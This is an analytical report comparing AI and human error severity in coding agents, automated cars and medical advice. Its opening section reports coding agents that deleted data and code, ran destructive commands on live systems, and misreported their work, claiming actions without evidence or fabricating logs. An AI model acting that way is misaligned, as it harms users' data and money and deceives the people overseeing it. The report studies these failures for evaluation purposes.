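The reviewers graded each failure from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical). They rated 150 as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 as high, meaning severe harm that took a lot of manual work to repair. Together these make up 60% of the failures. Users lost data in 170 cases and money in 48. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset, and it chose a database costing $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. The whole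 setup should have cost about $30. In another case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that didn't work.

Many agents also misreported what they had done. In 86 cases the agent claimed to have taken some action without evidence that it had, and in 53 it produced fake evidence, such as an invented log. False reports like these, or like the Replit agent's answer about recovering the data, can make the original mistake worse.

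More than 65% of the failures arose in fixing bugs or in setting up and configuring systems. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with an agent's freedom to change things. That is plausible, but the 65% is weak evidence for it, because people may use these agents most often to fix bugs. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million collections of code for traces of AI agents. They found bug-fixing terms in the descriptions of 55.4% of Claude Code's changes, compared with 41.8% of human changes in the same projects.

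The severity grades are better evidence. About two thirds of the failures in bug fixing and setup were rated high or critical, while more than half of those in writing documentation or speeding up code were rated medium or lower. This comparison is not affected by how often people use agents for each task, but it does depend on which failures they report.

### The missing denominator

In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. The catalogue counts agents' mistakes but not their tasks, and an error rate requires both, so the increase does not show that agents became seven times as dangerous.

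People used AI agents much more in 2026 than in 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twentyfold. If use had grown that much everywhere, a sevenfold rise in incidents would mean that incidents per unit of use had fallen by almost two thirds. The company was unusually keen on AI, so use elsewhere probably grew less. Without knowing how much less, we can't tell whether that rate rose or fell.

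Catalogues also exaggerate how severe a typical mistake is, because people are more likely to report the bad ones. Suppose agents make 10,000 mistakes, of which only 100 are severe. If users report half of the severe ones and one in 300 of the others, a catalogue will contain 50 severe mistakes and 33 minor ones. About 60% of the mistakes in the catalogue will be severe, compared with 1% of all the mistakes made. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue reports are biased towards visible, severe failures and that their data can't be used to calculate the chance of failure per task.

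Neither catalogue has a human control group. Programmers file issues about tools, not coworkers, and Wang and colleagues looked only for incidents involving AI agents. A survey of companies about outages caused by AI would have the same gap unless it also asked about outages caused by people, and how much of the work people and AI had each done.

Wang and colleagues partly worked around the missing denominator by turning incidents into tests. They rebuilt each incident offline with invented data, added a control version that lacked only the hazard, and had five current models attempt the task several times. In the test based on the Replit case, the agent has to repair a search function in a demonstration app. The project's test suite shares a database with the live site, so running it to check the repair wipes 1,206 records. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When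 the test suite used a temporary database instead, the records survived in all 15 sessions.

Wang and colleagues recreated 48 incidents with no attacker involved. Depending on the model, agents did harm in 20% to 31% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of those without it. The agents often seem to have overlooked the hazard. In a further experiment, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the rate of harm for all five models, to as little as 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

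These percentages measure how often an agent falls into a trap that another agent has already fallen into. They don't measure how often agents meet such traps at work, which is probably far less often. No engineers were tested for comparison, although they easily could have been. A careful engineer might have read the project's notes, which mentioned the shared database. But running a project's tests after a repair is good practice, so some engineers would surely have wiped the records too.

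### How often people undo AI-written changes

In a shared software project, programmers usually propose a change through a *pull request*, which others can review. If they accept the change, they merge it into the project. If it then causes trouble, they can *revert* it, or undo it. Projects record both merges and reverts, so researchers can calculate what share of merged changes were later reverted, and can often compare the rate for AI changes with the rate for human ones.

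In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents and 4,027 from people. All date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from fairly popular public projects. The human pull requests come from projects that also received AI changes. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days.

| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Share of merged changes later reverted |
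|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin (Cognition) | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones and Devin's about a quarter more often. The other three agents' revert rates were too close to the human rate to distinguish from it. Any average for "AI" depends heavily on Codex, which made most of the AI changes. The average AI revert rate is about 7.7% if every merged change counts equally, but 11.0%, almost the same as the human rate, if every agent counts equally.

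The revert rate covers only changes that got through review. Projects merged 76% of the human pull requests but 43% of Copilot's. Some of the unmerged requests may have been duplicates or unfinished work, but reviewers probably stopped many bad changes. If a project let Copilot merge its own changes, more than 12.5% might go wrong. The table therefore compares people and agents under their usual checks rather than equal ones.

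The tasks were not assigned at random, and Kraishan points out that people may give agents small, clearly defined jobs, which would make the agents look better than they are. But the agents in the study are well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Kraishan's method of detecting reverts also has problems. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it changed most and looked for later changes to that file whose descriptions mentioned a revert. This misses bad changes that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. It may also count reverts of other changes to the same file, which could help explain why the human rate is as high as 11.5%.

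Khosravani and Mockus found much lower rates for both people and AI. They counted commits, the individual saved steps that make up a larger change. Programmers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. For Aider, another coding agent, the figures were 0.17% against 0.90% for people. OpenHands did worse than people, with 1.38% against 1.03%. The human figures differ because each agent was compared with people in the same projects. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that programmers often use OpenHands in new projects, where they experiment more and so undo more.

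In both studies, some of the "human" changes were probably AI-written. Khosravani and Mockus emphasise that many tools leave almost no trace when programmers submit the code under their own names. This mixing makes any difference in quality between AI and human code look smaller than it is.

Khosravani and Mockus also tried to trace bugs to whoever had caused them. For each bug that a person fixed, the researchers checked who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change only about a third as often as it would have if it caused bugs in proportion to its share of all commits. But between 15% and 46% of recent commits were missing from the data, so the previous change on record was often not the real one. The researchers call this their weakest evidence. The method also ignores any bug that an agent both caused and fixed.

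### A company that doubled its output

Changes by different authors may differ because the authors had different work to do. A study by He and colleagues partly avoided this problem by following the same developers before and after they started to use AI.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. He and colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers made between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests each a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

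The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although a target like this could easily encourage careless work. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the average developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. If every revert does the same amount of harm, the company suffered more harm in total but less per pull request.

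The study also looked for bugs that developers had repaired without a full revert. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week after merging one of their AI-written pull requests than after merging one written without AI. Because developers who have just merged an AI-written change might be busier in general, the researchers used new features as a *placebo outcome*, something that buggy code should not affect. Developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, so the increase in bug fixes does not show that AI code needs more repairs.

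The placebo test would miss a bug that another developer fixed, or one that surfaced months later. A result less favourable to AI is that, at the April 2026 level of use, bug fixes per developer were an estimated 2.6 times what they would have been without AI, compared with 2.1 times for new features. This could mean that AI code had more bugs, or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. The researchers didn't have the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell which.

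Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing. Reverts didn't become more common, which is encouraging, but people can only revert a change after they notice a problem, and fewer people were reading the code.

He and colleagues say their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't prove that quality held up. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may not do as well.

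### Security flaws in code from older models

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) looked for faults that do no harm until an attacker finds them. AI code was worse than human code in two of the three programming languages they studied. Their study extends a 2025 comparison of about 500,000 code samples in Python and Java.

The study used 787,562 functions, small units of a program, from public projects in Python, Java and C. DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model each wrote their own version of every function from its description. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C. All of these models are far behind current ones. Automatic scanning software then searched the human and AI versions for insecure patterns and rated the severity of each pattern it found.

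In Python, the scanner flagged 5.6% of the human functions, 5.7% of Qwen's and 8.0% of those from each of the other two models. The severity ratings for Java and C show how much the answer depends on the language:

| Author | Java: high-severity share of flaws | Java: high-severity flaws per 1,000 functions | C: high-severity share of flaws | C: high-severity flaws per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
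| People | 8% | 4 | 23% | 48 |
| OpenAI model | 22% | 29 | 12% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 13% | 44 | 23% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7% | 6 | 18% | 23 |

In Java, GPT-3.5 and Qwen both produced more flaws than people did. The share of flaws that were severe was higher for GPT-3.5 than for people, and slightly lower for Qwen. In C, people did worst, and half of the flaws in their code were risks of *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than that memory can hold. The models made this mistake less often, though two of the three made more errors that could let an attacker run commands on the computer.

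The comparison is unfair to both sides. The human functions had an advantage because they came from real projects, where other people may have reviewed and corrected them over years, while the AI versions were first drafts by models that had not seen the rest of the program. In C, however, the human functions were more than twice as long on average, which gave them more room for flaws. About 16% of Qwen's C functions were empty or malformed, so the scanner could find no flaws in them.

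The scanner flags suspicious patterns without checking whether an attacker could use them. A high-severity flaw in a program that nobody can reach from outside may never hurt anyone. The ratings therefore measure only potential harm, though they are still more informative than a revert rate.

Agents working in real projects did better. Kraishan ran a similar but simpler scan on 8,933 of the pull requests and found a suspicious pattern in 2.9% of the agents' and 4.6% of the human ones. Passwords and similar secrets left in the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. Claude Code was an exception, with a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests. Its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a typical human one, which probably explains much of the gap. Per added line, Claude Code still had more suspicious patterns than people did,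 but the difference was very small.

Newer models still make such errors. Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the scanner found security flaws in about a third of its answers. They drew the tasks from a set they had chosen because earlier code for those tasks had many flaws, so the result can't be compared with the human rates above.

### Damage that revert rates miss

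None of the data deletions by AI agents in the case reports would have affected these revert rates. The agents at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS caused damage by running commands on live systems, not by proposing code changes. No reviewer saw the commands, and nobody could undo them with a revert. Pull requests are among the safest things an agent can produce, because other people can inspect them first and usually reverse them afterwards. A good record on pull requests is therefore weak evidence of how safely an agent would act with direct access to a database.

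The 90-day limit also excludes failures that take longer to appear. Microsoft's faulty July fix ran for more than three months before it brought down email in November. In a study with Kraishan's design, the fix would have counted as a success.

A revert rate also gives every failure the same weight. A misaligned button and a six-hour shutdown of an online shop each count as one revert. People and agents can therefore have the same revert rate even if the agents' worst mistakes are far more damaging.

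Suppose that 10% of changes need reverting, whether people or AI agents make them, and that each revert costs $500 on average. Reverts then cost an average of $50 per change for both. Suppose also that one human change in a million causes a disaster costing $10 million, compared with one agent change in 100,000. Disasters add an average of $10 per change for people and $100 for agents. The total expected cost is $60 per change for people and $150 for agents, although their revert rates are identical.

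These numbers are invented, but a study the size of Kraishan's, which followed about 23,000 merged AI changes, would be very unlikely to reveal such a difference. If one change in 100,000 caused a disaster, the study would have a 79% chance of seeing none. People could equally be causing more of the disasters, and the revert rates would look the same. To find out, researchers would need about a million changes of each kind and a record of how much damage each failure did. At the invented rates, they could expect around ten disasters from agents and one from people.

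## Crash records of automated cars and human drivers

Driving has the records that software work lacks. American companies must report their automated cars' crashes to a federal regulator, and police grade human drivers' crashes by injury in their reports. Where the mileage is known, researchers can calculate crashes per mile for both. Serious crashes are also hard to miss, so the worst mistakes are much more likely to be in the data.

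The best evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers, and the difference is largest for crashes with serious injuries. However, its cars have barely driven enough miles to show a difference in deaths, and crash records leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as blocking a street.

### Waymo's record by severity

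By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It builds this human baseline in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the places where its taxis operate.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
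3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them never reach the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags.

The comparison counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles were involved, or one per 100 miles. Dividing human crashes by total miles would therefore make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are when compared with an automated fleet whose cars mostly collide with human-driven ones.

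Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these totals:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

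The intervals allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Waymo has a lower error rate than human drivers, and its injury crashes were less severe on average. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or a death, compared with 5.7% for human drivers.

Waymo's count of serious crashes may be too low. The company classes a crash as serious only if a police report confirms a serious injury or a death, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. An earlier version of its figures, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, also implies three serious crashes. The count did not rise over the next 100 million or so miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes. That may be partly luck and partly missing police reports. Even if the true number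 were ten, the reduction compared with human drivers would be 83%.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that their first comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The next covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the newest figures, Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes with injuries, against 404 for human drivers. The advantage is smaller in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

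### An analysis from outside the company

A company that sells rides has an interest in these results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas.

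The researchers' main difficulty was that crashes of automated cars are reported more fully than those of human drivers. Until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot. People leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the company's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes of automated cars met or might have met this standard.

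Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68% reduction (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For crashes with a known injury, the reduction was 81% (interval: 68% to 89%). In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

The two analyses agree closely on injuries even though they use very different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap, since IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its taxis mostly drive. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, would still be about 64% below the adjusted IIHS figure,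 so the choice of baseline can considerably change the size of the advantage without removing it.

The IIHS analysis isn't fully independent, because the mileage and the crash descriptions both came from Waymo. Jang found a sign that such descriptions can mislead. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used companies' accounts of crashes to judge which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. People reading the same accounts might make some of the same errors.

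The human crash rate is also easier to beat because it includes drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate baseline, since it reflects how people actually drive, but point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody can calculate their crash rate without knowing how many miles they drive, and that figure isn't known.

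Waymo describes a study that also compares its cars with recent human-driven models, a somewhat higher standard. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than the recent models, so newer safety equipment explains very little of the advantage.

### How bad a crash is once it has happened

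Jang compared crashes without considering how often they happen, which allows the comparison to include companies that don't publish their mileage. After excluding minor incidents, Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28% of driverless cars' crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes.

Much of that difference comes from empty cars rather than from driving. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while a driverless taxi is often empty on its way to a passenger or a charging station. Just over half of the driverless cars in Jang's comparison were empty. When Jang counted only the occupied ones, the share of crashes with an injury rose to 44%. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

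Driving with no one in the car prevents injuries, but it doesn't show that the software makes milder mistakes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes did. Its figures for people outside the car are perhaps even better evidence, because empty seats can't explain much of the difference between its cars and human drivers. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 for human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, against 65.

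Tow records pose a similar problem. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was. The automated cars weren't necessarily more badly damaged, because companies also collect a car when a minor knock has left it unable to drive itself. A tow may therefore indicate a broken sensor rather than a violent crash.

Automated cars and human drivers have different kinds of crashes. In rear-end crashes above Jang's severity threshold, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. Automated cars also had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and relatively few crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path.

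Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose work Jang summarises, compared crashes of automated and human-driven cars under matched conditions. The automated cars did better in most conditions, but they were 5.25 times as likely as human-driven cars to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely to crash in turns. The sample included cars with driver assistance, in which a person is still responsible for the driving, so the study is weak evidence about driverless taxis.

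### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Traffic deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles of driving may not be enough to compare the death rates of automated cars and human drivers. The U.S. rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

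Suppose that a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is:

chance of no deaths = e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in n miles can therefore be fairly confident that its true rate is below 3/n. To show that it is below the national rate, it needs:

n = 3 ÷ (1.10 per 100 million miles) ≈ 273 million miles

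Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the requirement, even with no deaths. The requirement also rises as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles.

The national rate isn't the best baseline, though. It covers freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed, while Waymo's comparison counts vehicles in crashes. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. With this higher rate, a fleet needs fewer miles to show that it is safer. Every fatal crash in its own record increases the number:

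| Fatal events in the fleet's record | Miles needed to beat the national rate | Miles needed to beat the city rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Its category of serious injuries includes deaths, so at most three of the confirmed crashes were fatal. At the city rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo's cars had none or one. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, which is little evidence either way, since human drivers would have had only about one.

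The calculation also assumes that fatal crashes happen independently. This is reasonable for human drivers, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a bad update could affect the whole fleet at once. Waymo's total also combines many versions of the software, so a clean record over 273 million miles would be good evidence about the versions that drove those miles but weaker evidence about a newly installed one.

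### Failures that the averages hide

The Cruise crash of October 2023 is the best-known example of an automated car doing something a person probably wouldn't have done. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, but then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

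Most drivers who had just hit someone would get out and look before moving the car. But the human driver in this case fled, which is also a severe failure and something a robotaxi is unlikely to do. The crash shows that automated cars can make a bad accident worse in an unfamiliar way, but not that their worst mistakes are worse than those of human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

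Cruise stopped its driverless service that month, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Even a good average crash record might not have kept the service running. Teoh and colleagues mention only one other crash with such an effect, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past. Austin's school district reported that this continued after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025.

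Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and do so very often. But a driver who is fined may be more careful next time, while every Waymo car with the same software could repeat the error until engineers found a fix that worked. Crash statistics leave out almost all of these violations, because even a dangerous pass isn't counted unless it causes a crash.

The failure most typical of a shared system came on December 20, 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

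Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In unusual situations, a car can also send a request for help to a remote employee. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed thousands of dark intersections successfully, but that some had first sent requests for confirmation. With so many lights out at once, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

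On a normal day, a car that requests remote help might hold up a few drivers for a moment. During the blackout, each request made the other cars wait longer, so the harm grew faster than the number of cars needing help. Correlated errors raise expected harm under these conditions. The remote staff, normally a safeguard, became a bottleneck for the whole fleet. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark traffic lights, but they don't depend on a shared support team to proceed.

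The blackout hardly affects Waymo's safety record either. The record includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stalled Waymo car, but not delays to ambulances. Comparing the total harm from the blackout would require data on how long the cars blocked each street and whom they delayed, and the same data for human drivers.

### Why the result doesn't transfer to language models

Waymo's record is strong evidence against the idea that AI mistakes are always worse than human ones, but it doesn't show that other companies' automated cars are safe. Of the crashes that Cruise reported, 35% were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a reasonable person to call the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise published too little mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate its crash rate. Companies with poor results have less reason to volunteer their mileage, so the public record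 may favour the safest companies.

The limits on Waymo's cars probably also contribute to the result. The cars do one job in selected cities that rarely see snow, and the comparison excludes freeway miles. Waymo tests each software version before release, and remote staff can help with difficult situations. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, takes requests on almost any subject, and a company can give it access to a live database without comparable testing.

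An automated car can usually slow down or stop when its software is uncertain, although the blackout was an exception. An AI agent can also stop and ask, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's data guessed instead. A car's speed and weight limit the damage it can do in one crash, while the damage an agent can do depends on its permissions.

According to Waymo, the main causes of fatal crashes include speeding, alcohol or drugs, and distraction. Software that obeys the speed limit and never drinks avoids many of the worst human crashes, even if its judgement is no better than a good driver's. Drunkenness probably explains far fewer of the worst mistakes that engineers make with databases, so sobriety gives an AI agent a much smaller advantage there.

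## Medical errors graded by harm in controlled comparisons

Automated cars and human drivers make different trips, so even good crash records compare them only roughly. Medical researchers can make a more direct comparison by giving a doctor and a language model the same case. Reviewers who don't know who wrote which answer then list the errors in both and grade how much harm each error could do. This measures severity separately from error rate. It also subjects the doctor and the model to the same checks, because the reviewers grade both answers before anyone acts on them.

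These comparisons don't support the claim that a typical AI error is worse than a typical doctor's error. When models summarise hospital records, they make more errors than doctors, but the errors are about equally harmful. When models give advice on written cases, they often do better than the doctors in the study. But most of these studies grade potential harm, and the trials with real patients were too small to detect rare, severe harm.

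### Errors in hospital records

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay for whoever takes over the patient's care. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of this summary for 100 stays at a San Francisco hospital and compared its versions with those doctors had written at the time. For each stay, two hospital doctors checked both versions against all the earlier notes and graded every error from 0 to 7, where 1 means mild, temporary distress and 4 means potential for permanent harm.

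Zhu and colleagues used a similar method and scale, with models from November 2025, for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. The document was the record of a senior doctor's first ward round, which sets out the diagnosis and treatment plan.

| | US doctors | GPT-4 Turbo | Chinese doctors | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per record | 1.82 | 2.91 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |
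| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Average harm per error (0–7) | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Average harm of the whole record (0–7) | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

In both studies, the models' errors were about as harmful on average as the doctors' errors. The models made more errors, and most of the extra ones were omissions. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had 60% more errors than the doctors' summaries, so the expected harm was also about 60% higher. The reviewers' harm grades for whole summaries differed even more, at 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.36 for the doctors, but both are below the grade for mild, temporary distress.

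Neither study found a significant difference between models and doctors, even in fabrications, which Williams and colleagues call hallucinations. One Chinese record written by a doctor listed blood pressure drugs that the patient had never received. Williams and colleagues suggest that some of their doctors' apparent hallucinations were true, because a doctor may know things about a patient that are not in the notes.

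The most severe errors, those with potential for permanent harm, were rare. GPT-4 Turbo made six (2.1% of its errors), and the doctors made five (2.7% of theirs). Ten of the eleven were omissions. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the model and the doctors at this level of severity.

In the Chinese study, two of the doctors' records had potential for permanent harm or worse, compared with five of GPT-5.1's and eight of DeepSeek's. Zhu and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant and that the difference in average harm per record is not, but recalculating the tests from their published counts and averages gives the opposite result for each. The difference in average harm is much too large to be chance, while a split as uneven as two, five and eight would occur about 16% of the time even if all three groups were equally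 risky. The study is therefore good evidence that the models' records had more potential for harm on average, but only weak evidence that more of them could cause permanent harm or worse.

A high overall quality score can hide these errors. The Chinese reviewers also scored each record for quality, and DeepSeek's records got the highest average, 24.14 out of 25, compared with 23.86 for the doctors', even though DeepSeek made nearly twice as many errors.

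A Dutch hospital tested an AI summary tool built into its records system on 292 stays in April 2025. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the tool's summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the tool's. The reviewers did not grade the harm from each error.

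### Advice on cases that a doctor found difficult

The current version of *First, do NOHARM*, from 2026, tests medical advice rather than summaries. Its 100 core cases are based on questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists about real patients. Each case also has ten variants, which change details that should not affect the advice.

The grading works as follows:

1. Eight language models propose things a doctor might do in each case, both sensible and harmful. Physicians reduce these to 4,249 distinct actions.
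2. Three physicians separately rate each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission.
3. Ratings further from the middle mean more severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.
4. A language model compares each answer with the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

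In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure and blue skin, but wanted to continue the treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her the drug again, more slowly and after preventive medication. The paper presents Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

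The main analysis covered 20 recent models and four specialised medical tools, which search medical sources before they answer. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. AMBOSS, which sells medical reference products, says its own tool had the 2.9% rate. The specialised tools as a group did better than the best general models.

Doing nothing would have had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's advice was safer than no action. Refusing to answer can also hurt a patient. But no action is a weak baseline, because a doctor who gets no advice from an AI system usually follows their own plan.

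Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, partly because the strict grading often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might have added anyway. The researchers acknowledge that some of these omissions would be errors only if a doctor treated the advice as complete.

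### How the doctors compared

The researchers also gave the cases to 101 American physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

The researchers scored plans with a measure that gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. It combines two quantities. *Precision* is the weighted share of the recommended actions that were appropriate, and *recall* is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan included:

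score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a case calls for four actions with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1, for a total of 34. A plan that includes only the two most important actions has a recall of 32/34, or 94%. A plan that includes everything except the most important action has a recall of 10/34, or 29%. If neither plan recommends anything inappropriate, their scores are 0.97 and 0.45, even though the second plan contains more correct actions.

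Physicians with access to AI scored higher than those without it, but lower than leading models working alone. The models also did better in an earlier version of the paper, in which the best ones beat generalist physicians on safety by an average of 9.7%, according to a summary by the company OwnYourAI.

This is fairly strong evidence that leading models give better first advice on such cases than a generalist does. It doesn't show that they beat specialists, because doctors had already found these questions hard enough to refer to a specialist. The test may favour models somewhat, because language models proposed the list of possible actions, and a good idea that only a physician had might earn no credit. The score also combines the number of errors with their severity, so it can't show whether a physician's average error was milder or worse than a model's.

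The physicians could have gained much more from the AI. Those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did, evidently because the physicians and the model missed different things.

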